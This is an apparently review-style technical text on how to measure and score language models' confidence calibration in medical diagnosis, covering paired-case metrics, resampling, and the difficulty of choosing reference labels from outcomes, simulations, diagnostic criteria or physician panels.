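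The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When UC Irvine (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers said models could be trained to write explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. The experiment did not train a model, so it shows how readers respond to well-matched wording but not whether a model can produce it reliably.

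Better wording did not lead readers to choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. They could tell when an answer was doubtful but rarely knew the right one. Patients are better able to act on a doubtful diagnosis, because they can see a doctor.

The illness also changes how people read a hedge. In the French experiment described earlier, Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that participants took "possibly" to mean a 67% chance of deafness on average but a 59% chance of insomnia, although the two were about equally common. The 295 participants who thought the doctor was expressing doubt in both cases gave averages of 56% and 57%. The difference therefore seems to come from participants who thought the doctor was being tactful instead of expressing doubt.

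It is unclear whether people expect the same tact from a chatbot. If they do, a reply that calls both a stomach infection and bowel cancer "possible" will make the cancer sound more likely, even if the model gives them equal probability. An illness's frequency also matters, because people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a more frequent event, according to research reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues.

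Mappers trained on trivia can't learn either effect, because the answers to trivia questions aren't frightening. The radiology ranking has a similar limitation, because Rabaey and colleagues hid the name of the finding when their models compared sentences. This isolates the meaning of the hedge but removes the severity that patients respond to. A test of what patients understand needs to show raters the diagnosis and use the same hedge for mild and serious illnesses.

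## Scoring whether confidence moves by the right amount

A single calibration score for all answers can hide a model's failure to adjust its confidence, even when the test cases are carefully graded. Suppose a test has 100 clear cases and 100 doubtful ones, and each doubtful case is a clear case with the deciding fact removed. A model gets 90 of the clear cases and 50 of the doubtful ones right, and always states 70% confidence. It is right 70% of the time overall, so its ECE across all 200 cases is zero, even though it is underconfident by 20 points on the clear cases and overconfident by 20 points on the doubtful ones.

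The table compares it with three other invented models that give the same diagnoses. Since accuracy falls by 40 points between the two levels, confidence should too.

| Confidence, clear and doubtful | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Gap, clear | Gap, doubtful | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
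| 75% and 65% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.193 | −15 | +15 | −10 |
| 100% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.180 | +10 | +10 | −40 |

A constant confidence of 70% again gets a perfect ECE, while the third model gets a worse one even though its confidence at least moves in the right direction. The last three models have the same AUROC. The third model's confidence moved only a quarter as far as it should have, which can't be seen from its Brier score of 0.193.

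*Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this kind of hidden error *grouping loss*. A model can be calibrated on average at a given confidence while being right much more often on some groups of cases than on others. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models. Finding the groups is usually the hard part, but in a graded test the test writer has already defined them.

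### The gap at each level

The simplest remedy is to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each level $\ell$:

$$g_\ell = \text{conf}_\ell - \text{acc}_\ell$$

A positive gap means overconfidence. The sign matters because averaging −20 and +20 would hide the constant model's errors again.

A zero gap shows only that a model's average confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is right on half of the doubtful cases, and states 90% confidence for a random half of them and 10% for the rest. Its average confidence is 50%, so its gap is zero, but its Brier score on those cases is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a model that always states 50%. Reporting the Brier score for each level exposes this problem. The report should also include accuracy, because a model that is right 20% of the time and states 20% confidence has a zero gap too.

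### The change between two versions

Paired cases let the researcher compare more directly how far confidence moved when the evidence changed with how far it should have moved. The researcher has to follow the same diagnosis in both versions. If blood in the urine changes a model's answer from "appendicitis, 60%" to "kidney stone, 60%", its stated confidence is unchanged, but its probability of appendicitis has fallen to 40% or less.

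Percentage points are an awkward unit for this comparison. A finding that is ten times as common in ill people as in well people raises a 50% probability to 91%, but a 90% probability only to 99%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases. The change in log-odds, known as the *weight of evidence*, is the same for both:

$$w = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities before and after the change, and $w$ is 2.3 in both examples. In the earlier Bayes example, replacing "definitely" with "maybe" should lower the probability of illness from 42% to 23%, a $w$ of about −0.9. A model that lowered it only to 35% would have a $w$ of −0.3, a third of the warranted change.

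On the log-odds scale, moving from 99% to 99.9% also counts as 2.3, although few patients would notice the difference, and a probability of 100% makes $w$ infinite. The change in percentage points is therefore worth reporting as well.

A model can change its confidence by the right amount and still be miscalibrated. The fourth model in the table moves by exactly 40 points, but its confidence is ten points too high at both levels. The average change can also look right when confidence moves too far on half of the pairs and barely moves on the other half, so the spread across pairs matters.

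The most thorough use of this measure comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models hypotheses about drugs, genes and inherited traits, followed by up to 16 experimental results, one at a time. After each result, the model stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Among updates that started from similar probabilities, the researchers grouped the updates by size and compared the actual odds that the hypotheses in each group were true. They summarised the result as a slope $\beta$, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large.

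Every model changed its confidence too much. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. A Qwen3 version that the researchers trained on the Brier score had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell between the two. Another trained version, a classifier that outputs a probability directly, had the best Brier score (0.177) and AUROC (0.820) of all the models but a slope of only 0.41, so a model can forecast well and still update too much.

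Part of the measured overreaction may be noise. A model that writes its probability as text can give different numbers for the same evidence, and this random variation pushes the slope towards zero. The classifier always gives the same number for the same evidence, so random variation can't explain its low slope.

### A clinical test of paired changes

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used intensive-care records to test paired changes, mostly with the small model Qwen3-8B. The model estimated the risk that a patient would need invasive ventilation within 24 hours. The researchers then supplied better or worse respiratory measurements at three strengths.

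| Strength of the new evidence | Average rise after worse measurements | Average fall after better measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points |

The estimate moved in the right direction in at least 87% of cases, and stronger evidence almost always produced a larger change. But the study had no figure for how much the estimate should have changed, so it can't show whether a 45-point change was too large.

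Zeng and Zhang conclude that the model responds more strongly to deterioration than to improvement. An estimate of 30% has more room to rise than to fall, so they divide each change by the room available. After this correction, the difference reverses slightly for subtle evidence but remains for moderate and strong evidence.

However, the correction doesn't match Bayes' rule. If equally strong evidence multiplied or divided the odds by ten, a 30% risk should rise to 81% or fall to 4%. The rise covers 73% of the distance to 100%, while the fall covers 86% of the distance to 0%, so even a perfect model would appear to give more weight to improvement. Above 50%, the bias is reversed. The strongest support for the researchers' conclusion is that the extra weight given to bad news was greatest at the lowest starting risks, where the correction should have hidden it. Comparing log-odds would avoid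 the problem, but the better and worse measurements would still need to be equally informative.

The study also shows why each version of a case needs its own conversation. When the researchers told the model that its previous estimate was 90% instead of 10%, its new estimate was 26 points higher on average, even though the current measurements were the same. If a model answers the clear version first, its answer to the doubtful one may partly repeat its first estimate.

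For some comparisons, Zeng and Zhang used absolute error, the distance between the stated risk and the outcome. This measure favours extreme answers. If the true risk is 60%, a model that states 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48, but one that states 100% has an expected error of only 0.40. Squared error favours the accurate answer, with an expected error of 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

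### When confidence should stay the same

Stylistic hedges should not change a model's confidence, so the natural score is the average absolute difference in confidence between the plain and hedged versions. The signed average should accompany this score because it shows whether hedging tends to lower confidence, but it can't replace the absolute average because rises and falls cancel out.

Sending the plain message twice shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model. It also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change. Setting this tolerance matters because a small test can miss a real difference. If the tolerance is 3 points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the signed average should lie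 between −3 and +3.

Models vary in how well they ignore uninformative text. In Zeng and Zhang's study, repeating earlier evidence left Qwen3-8B's estimate unchanged 97% of the time. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) inserted either repeated findings or irrelevant text into diagnostic cases. The next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model, although neither addition contained new medical information.

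As noted earlier, a model that never adjusts its confidence would score perfectly here.

### Scoring the whole differential

When the model gives a probability for each possible diagnosis, the researcher can compare the whole list with a reference distribution, such as one from a panel of physicians. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for diagnosis $k$ and $q_k$ is the reference, the distances based on the Brier and log scores are

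$$D_{\text{Brier}} = \sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2 \qquad D_{\text{log}} = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Both are zero for a perfect match. For the man with stomach pain, the reference assigns 60% to appendicitis, 20% to a stomach infection, 10% to a kidney stone and 10% to everything else.

| Model's probabilities, in the same order | Brier distance | Log distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 0 |
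| 80%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 60%, 1%, 38%, 1% | 0.123 | 0.70 |
| 25% each | 0.170 | 0.30 |

The third list has exactly the right confidence in appendicitis but almost rules out a stomach infection. It would get a perfect score if only the leading diagnosis counted. It is worse than an even spread of probability by the log distance but better by the other distance, because the log distance heavily penalises a near-zero probability for a plausible condition. The log distance is therefore useful for detecting models that dismiss plausible alternatives. It becomes infinite if the model gives such a condition 0%, so the researcher has to set a minimum probability in advance, perhaps 1%.

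If most of the reference lists are similar, a model could do fairly well on either distance by giving every patient the usual causes of stomach pain. Reporting separate results for each level, and for the change between levels, would reveal this. If the reference is wrong, a model that makes the same errors scores better than one that is right.

Scores can also compare two differentials with each other. Feng and colleagues did this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each differential's log distance from their midpoint. It suits tests of invariance because it treats neither differential as correct and stays finite even when one gives a diagnosis zero probability. When the researchers changed the order of the evidence, the models that were still waiting to decide once the evidence was sufficient had nearly the same differentials in both orders. But the final outcomes often differed,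 so decisions and probabilities again need separate scores.

### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

AUROC normally rises when a task gets easier. In easy tasks, mistakes tend to happen in borderline cases, where confidence is low, so right and wrong answers are easier to separate. A model's AUROC could therefore be lower on doubtful cases than on clear ones even if the model is no worse at judging its own answers.

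Psychologists developed *meta-d′* to correct for this in tasks with two possible answers. They first measure how well the answers themselves distinguish the two possibilities:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If a model diagnoses appendicitis in 84% of patients who have it and 16% of those who don't, $d'$ is $z(0.84) - z(0.16)$ = 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal judge would need to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. The *M-ratio* is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, so if meta-$d'$ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers.

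Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, while AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with $d'$. In one comparison, Mistral's judgments of speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek's judgments of sentiment.

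The M-ratio doesn't measure calibration. Servajean and Servajean give the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are far too high for the wrong ones.

It also needs a lot of data. Each estimate in their study used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences, far more than most sets of clinical cases contain. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on data from human volunteers and found none ideal for every purpose. Rahnev also warns that mixing conditions can strongly affect the scores, which is a reason not to pool clear and doubtful cases here either.

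Most diagnostic tests have more than two possible answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli explains that forcing free-text answers into this framework puts the M-ratio near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper, then replaced it with the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. For the invented models, that share is 0% when the stated confidence is always 70%, and about 17% when it is either 90% or 50%. The share would also be about 17% if the 90% and 50% were changed to 99% and 98%, so it doesn't measure calibration either.

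Marking errors can distort any of these measures. Cacioli's original scoring program marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, because it often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the marks, Mistral-7B fell from first to third among four models. The same errors could occur when scoring free-text diagnoses.

### Revision without an answer key

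*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) measures self-monitoring by how models change their minds. It has 130 cases, 27 of them medical differentials, and most have no single correct answer. A model first rates its confidence in five claims about a case, then reviews its answer using a checklist, and finally revises it after reading eight other models' views and a summary of the consensus.

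One part of the score measures whether a model changes its confidence selectively and in proportion to the disagreement. Another compares the Brier score before and after revision. Where there is no correct answer, the benchmark uses the share of 28 models that agree with the majority as the target probability. This rewards movement towards the consensus, which can be wrong. Three stronger models judged the consensus wrong on 43 of the 650 claims, and the researchers reversed the scoring direction for those.

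All 35 models scored between 49.9 and 60.3 on this updating component. GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 53.7. Abtahi and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't measure meta-d′ and acknowledge that a model whose first answer was already well calibrated has little reason to change it.

Five models revised 96% of their claims when given the checklist, compared with 37% after a general request to review the answer. Neither request contained new evidence. A test that asks a model to "update" its diagnosis therefore needs a control that makes the same request without changing the case.

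### Sample size and resampling

With $n$ independent cases and accuracy $a$, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 100 cases at 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. The constant model's 20-point gap would be clear, but a 5-point one would not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap near 50% accuracy, a test needs about 200 cases per level if the gap is 10 points, and nearly 800 if it is 5.

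Extra versions of the same case don't solve this. Suppose a test has seven versions of each of 100 cases, and a model gets either all seven right or all seven wrong. The 700 answers then contain no more information about accuracy than 100 would, but the formula would give a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a real reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

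The solution is to resample whole cases. The researcher draws 100 cases at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all versions of each case together. The researcher then recalculates every score, repeats this 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Igoe and colleagues, Zeng and Zhang, and Feng and colleagues all resampled this way, using whole hypotheses, hospital stays or cases. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates the resampling and also estimates how many test items a comparison needs.

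Pairing two versions of each case makes changes in confidence easier to measure. If confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points across cases, and scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.8, the average change across 100 pairs has a standard error of about 1 point. With two unrelated sets of 100 cases, it would be about 2 points. The warranted change is often less certain than the measured one. If the researcher estimates it from a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50%, its standard error could be nearly 6 points.

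Calibration error also has an upward bias, because chance gaps in either direction count as error. A perfectly calibrated model that states 50% on 100 cases will show an average gap of 4 points. Splitting those cases into ten bins of ten raises the average gap to about 12. This is one reason ECE depends on the bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that adds bins only while accuracy keeps rising with confidence, and Igoe and colleagues replaced the bins with a smooth curve. In a graded test, the levels can serve as fixed bins.

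### A scoring recipe

For a test with several certainty levels, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, set the warranted change for each pair of versions and the tolerance for stylistic hedges.
2. Run each version in a separate conversation, repeat it several times, and average the probabilities for each diagnosis.
3. Report accuracy, average confidence, the signed gap and the Brier score at every level.
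4. For each pair with different evidence, follow one diagnosis and compare its change with the warranted change, in points and log-odds. Report how many pairs moved the wrong way.
5. For each stylistic pair, compare the absolute change with the change between two runs of the same message.
6. If the model gives a differential, report its Brier and log distances from the reference at each level.
7. Report AUROC within each level, and add the M-ratio only for two-answer tasks with thousands of cases.
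8. Calculate every confidence interval by resampling whole cases with all their versions.

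## Deciding what the correct level of confidence is

One patient's outcome can't show whether 60% was the right confidence in a diagnosis. Suppose one model gives the man with stomach pain a 60% chance of appendicitis, another gives him 95%, and a scan then shows appendicitis. The squared error is 0.16 for the 60% answer and 0.0025 for the 95% answer, so the overconfident model looks better. But if 100 men send the same message and 60 of them have appendicitis, the average squared error is 0.24 for the 60% answer and 0.36 for the 95% answer.

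Researchers rarely have 100 such men, so they usually take the reference label from another source. The table shows invented labels from five sources for his message.

| Source | Label for the man's message | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of similar patients | 60% | How many of them had appendicitis |
| A simulation with known probabilities | 60%, if the simulation is realistic | How often simulated patients with these symptoms have appendicitis |
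| Written diagnostic criteria | "Criteria not met" | Whether the message contains the required findings |
| Votes of ten physicians | 10 out of 10 for appendicitis | Agreement on the most likely diagnosis |
| Probabilities from ten physicians | 75% on average | How sure the physicians are |

### Counting outcomes

Outcome frequencies match the definition of calibration, but estimating them requires many patients. To estimate a frequency of 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 370 people who sent the same message. Seven versions of the message would require about 2,600 people.

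Real patients rarely send identical messages, so the researcher has to decide which differences to ignore. For example, a group of everyone with lower-right pain includes both people whose pain moved and people whose pain didn't, and the group's average may be wrong for both.

Medical records also miss some outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people send the message and 600 of them (60%) have appendicitis. The researcher can see records only for the 700 who go to one hospital, and 546 of those (78%) have appendicitis. The other 300 go elsewhere or stay at home, and only 54 of them have it. A label based on the hospital's records would be 18 points too high.

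Even a complete count applies only to the population it came from. If the odds of appendicitis are a third as high among chatbot users as among emergency patients, symptoms that indicate a 60% chance of appendicitis in the emergency department indicate a 33% chance for a chatbot user.

The final diagnosis can be uncertain too. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that in dermatology, pathologists agree only moderately even when they use histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Borgohain and Mariathas cite similar findings for breast biopsies. Agreement was 75.3% overall but 48% for borderline cases with abnormal cells, and pathologists who saw such a case twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

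### Patients from a simulation

A simulation avoids the shortage of patients, because the researcher chooses how common each disease is and how often it causes each symptom. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of disease $d$ for a patient with findings $E$:

$$P(d\mid E)=\frac{P(d)\,P(E\mid d)}{\sum_{d'}P(d')\,P(E\mid d')}$$

The best-known dataset of this kind is DDXPlus, which has about 1.3 million synthetic patients and covers 49 diseases related to coughs, sore throats and breathing problems. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) sampled each patient's age, sex and disease, then the symptoms and medical history that go with that disease. They took the probabilities from a company's database, which was compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers.

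Each patient also has a differential diagnosis with probabilities. The researchers entered each patient's findings into the company's separate rule-based diagnostic system and rescaled its scores to add up to 100%, so these probabilities are not the ones that Bayes' rule would give.

One patient is a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung. She smokes, has had a collapsed lung before, and has a family history of the condition. The system gave this diagnosis a probability of 6%, ranking it below six other conditions, including unstable angina at 26%. A doctor who reviewed her case said the diagnosis was atypical for someone like her but possible, and valued the list because it would prompt questions about her heart.

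The dataset contains strong evidence that these probabilities are too spread out. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two programs that named the simulated disease correctly 99.2% and 97.2% of the time. The findings must therefore nearly always identify the disease, and the correct confidence in the leading disease must average at least 99%. But the rule-based system ranked the simulated disease first for only a little over 70% of patients. A model scored against the rule-based system's lists would lose points for giving the probabilities that the simulation implies.

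The simulated diseases also have unrealistic frequencies. To keep a few common illnesses from dominating, the researchers raised every rate below 10% to 10% and cut every rate above 100% (more than one episode per person per year) to 100%. Suppose a cold has a rate of 200% and a rare lung disease has a rate of 0.1%, and a patient's symptoms are 100 times as common with the lung disease as with the cold. If these are the only two possibilities, the real chance of the lung disease is about 5%, but the adjusted rates make it 91%.

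The researchers also discarded patients whose simulated disease was missing from the system's list, and removed listed conditions that weren't among the 49 diseases. The removed conditions had held 10% of the probability on average. The right answer is therefore always on the list, as in a multiple-choice exam, which raises the correct confidence in each remaining condition.

*H-DDx* (2025) used 730 DDXPlus cases to test differential diagnosis and kept the dataset's distorted disease frequencies. These cases can still show whether a model considers the right conditions. To use them for calibration, a researcher should ignore the published differentials and estimate the probabilities from the simulated patients. Those probabilities would be correct only for the simulated population, so the prompt would have to include how common each disease is in that population.

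### Diagnostic criteria

Psychiatric criteria define the illness, so a person who meets the DSM-5 criteria for major depression has it. The criteria can settle a diagnosis without a scan or follow-up, but only if the facts of the case are known. In the DSM-5 field trials, which Borgohain and Mariathas also cite, the diagnosis of major depression had a reliability of only 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

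A patient's message often leaves out facts that the diagnostic criteria require. *MENTALBENCH*, the psychiatric benchmark described earlier, contains 3,450 self-reports deliberately written to fall short of the criteria. A self-report of depression might mention three symptoms, although DSM-5 requires five. The answer key still lists major depressive disorder as the only correct answer.

The researchers' reason is that patients describe their main complaints and omit the rest. This is realistic, but the profile behind the message also contains only three symptoms, so there is no hidden record of the other two. The benchmark's own rules could also point to adjustment disorder, the diagnosis they give when depressive symptoms follow a stressful event and don't meet the criteria for a major depressive episode.

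The label is adequate for judging which listed disorder fits best, but it is a poor target for confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the labelled disorder in 91% of the self-reports, so it would need an average confidence of 91% to appear calibrated. Suppose further questions would confirm major depression in 55 of 100 real patients who mention the same three symptoms. A model that gave these patients a 55% chance of major depression would be right, but it could look underconfident by 36 points on similar benchmark cases.

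Expert review only partly supports the labels. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist rated 220 of the benchmark's cases from 1 to 5 for diagnostic validity, and gave the same score to 55.5% of them. Their average scores were high (4.55 and 4.34), so many of their disagreements were probably between a 4 and a 5. But the averages and agreement rate combine all four types of case, and a case can be a valid picture of depression without proving that the patient has it.

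To train ConfiDx (2025), a language model meant to recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain, Zhou and colleagues instead labelled clinical notes by whether the diagnostic criteria were met. A note with three of the five required symptoms would count as uncertain. In *The value of doubt*, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of training makes models more useful, because models often fail to notice when clinical data are too limited for a definitive diagnosis.

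These labels suit a test of whether a model recognises missing evidence. But they have only two levels, so a patient with four of five symptoms gets the same label as a patient with one, even though the probability of major depression might be 80% for the first and 10% for the second. A note may also lack a required finding because the doctor didn't write it down. Outside psychiatry, criteria usually identify a disease without defining it, so even a patient who meets all of them may not have the disease.

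### What votes and rankings measure

When researchers have neither outcomes nor usable criteria, they can ask a panel of physicians. The simplest label is the majority's diagnosis. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* objects that this label is the same whether 6 of 10 experts call an image positive or all 10 do.

Keeping each annotator's vote, instead of only the majority label, preserves their disagreement. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tests this on about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions. It draws each image's label at random from the annotators' votes, calculates expected calibration error (ECE), and averages the result over 100 draws. If 6 of 10 annotators chose melanoma, the label is melanoma in about 60 draws, so the target confidence is 60% instead of the 100% that a majority label would give.

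That experiment simulated nine annotators per image, and how often they disagreed depended only on the image's diagnosis. A textbook melanoma and a barely recognisable one had the same expected split, so these labels can't show whether a model's confidence is lower for harder images.

Even with real physicians, the share of votes for a diagnosis measures agreement that it is the most likely one, not the probability that the patient has it. If ten perfectly calibrated physicians each give the man a 60% chance of appendicitis, all ten will vote for appendicitis, although 40 in 100 such patients have something else.

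Physicians can rank several diagnoses instead of choosing one. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies a dataset in which dermatologists listed possible conditions from photographs, with a confidence for each. Earlier researchers had kept only the order of the conditions, because confidence values weren't comparable between dermatologists.

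A common way to combine such lists is *inverse rank normalisation*, which *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) also uses. The first condition on each list gets 1 point, the second gets 1/2 and the third gets 1/3. Each condition's share is its points from all the lists divided by the total points. This discards how sure each dermatologist was. A list with melanoma at 95% and a mole at 5% becomes 67% and 33%, and so does a list with 51% and 49%.

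In one of the study's examples, six dermatologists disagreed about a growth that might be a hemangioma (a harmless cluster of blood vessels) or a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer). Two ranked hemangioma alone first, one ranked it equal with melanoma and a skin tag, and one listed only melanoma. The other two put different conditions first, and one of them listed hemangioma second and melanoma third.

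If tied conditions share a rank, inverse rank normalisation gives hemangioma about 30% and melanoma about 29%. If the answer key had only one label per image, that label would be hemangioma, and "melanoma" would count as wrong.

Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with many sets of probabilities compatible with the rankings, and counted how often each condition came first. For at least a quarter of the images, the leading condition was significantly uncertain. The same classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable labels, so a small lead over another classifier may not show that it is better. The results also depend on a setting for how much the researcher trusts the dermatologists, which has no known correct value.

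Annotators can disagree because they make mistakes or because the case is missing information. More annotators or better training can reduce the mistakes, but they can't add information to a photograph. Two dermatologists who discussed the most uncertain cases with the researchers attributed most of the disagreement to missing information. In a conversation, a doctor could reduce some of that doubt by asking how long the growth had been there.

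### When the physicians are miscalibrated

Asking physicians for probabilities avoids the problem with votes, since ten physicians who all say 60% produce a label of 60%. But if the physicians are poorly calibrated, the labels will be too.

When 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed written cases, they were right 55.3% of the time on two easier cases and 5.8% on two harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If those scores correspond to a 72% and 64% probability of being right, the internists were overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

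Other studies found a similarly weak link between confidence and accuracy. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 whether or not they solved the case. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, differences in average confidence between medical residents explained only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy.

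Agreement among clinicians may sometimes track a case's difficulty better than their stated confidence does. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, physiotherapists diagnosed three cases of back pain. The most popular diagnosis got 94.5% of the votes in the easy case, 44.1% in the medium one and 41.7% in the difficult one. Average confidence was 75.7, 61.9 and 62.6 out of 100. If each case had one correct diagnosis, at most 44.1% of the physiotherapists were right on the medium case and 41.7% on the difficult one, so on average they were overconfident by at least 17.8 and 20.9 points.

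Averaging a panel's answers cancels errors that differ between its members, but not overconfidence they share. The panel may also underestimate how much confidence should change between two versions of a case. The internists' accuracy fell by about 50 points between easier and harder cases, while their confidence fell by 8. If a panel reacted just as weakly to the deletion of a fact that should lower confidence from 90% to 50%, its confidence would fall by about 6 points, and a model that made the correct 40-point change would appear to overreact. Physicians may respond more strongly when the same case loses a fact than when they move to a different case, but test designers who rely on physicians have to check this.

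Checking the calibration of a panel of physicians requires cases with known outcomes, mixed in with the others. If the diagnoses a physician is 80% confident in are right only 60% of the time, the researcher can lower that physician's other estimates accordingly. This takes many cases, because with 40 such diagnoses the 60% figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Pooling the panel's answers gives a more precise correction for the overconfidence its members share.

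### Disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench shows that physicians disagree even on a simpler task. The part of it that Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed in February 2026 contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a health conversation, a model's reply and one criterion for a good reply, then marked the criterion as met or not met. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion.

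Differences in how strictly physicians marked explained little of their disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

For 8,526 cases, the researchers also had labels for the type of uncertainty in the conversation, which physicians had agreed on separately.

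| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds of disagreement, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Reducible uncertainty more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so it is a poor predictor of which cases a panel will disagree on.

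The physicians graded replies but never assigned a confidence level to a diagnosis. Two physicians who put the chance of appendicitis at 30% and 80% could agree that a reply met the criterion of recommending an examination. The result for irreducible uncertainty may therefore show only that physicians agree on how a reply should handle ambiguity, and it doesn't show that they agree on probabilities in ambiguous cases. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement of the seven groups, at 19.2%, and criteria about seeking context had the highest, at 30.0%.

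Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling information gaps in test conversations to reduce disagreement. This would help a test of medical knowledge, but a calibration test needs some of those gaps, because it measures how a model responds to them.

They also recommend keeping the full distribution of labels, although HealthBench has too few physicians per case to show it well. Exactly two physicians labeled 94.1% of cases. Suppose 80% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met. Two randomly chosen physicians would both mark it as met 64% of the time, split 32% of the time and both mark it as not met 4% of the time. The recorded share would then be 100%, 50% or 0%, although the correct share is 80%.

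### Script concordance tests

A script concordance test takes disagreement among a panel into account when scoring answers. Medical educators designed it to measure how new information changes a clinician's judgment. An item for the man with stomach pain might read: "You are considering appendicitis. You then learn that he has blood in his urine. How does this change the likelihood of appendicitis?" The answers run from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

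The usual scoring method divides the number of panel members who chose an answer by the number who chose the most popular one. With a panel of ten, the credits could be:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Blood in the urine suggests a kidney stone, but an inflamed appendix can also cause it by irritating the urinary tract. Answers of −1 and 0 are therefore both reasonable, and the scoring gives credit for either.

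Liam McCoy and colleagues tested language models on 750 such questions from 10 datasets. In their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 covered ten models, and the best scored 67.8%, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. Developers have since released much stronger models.

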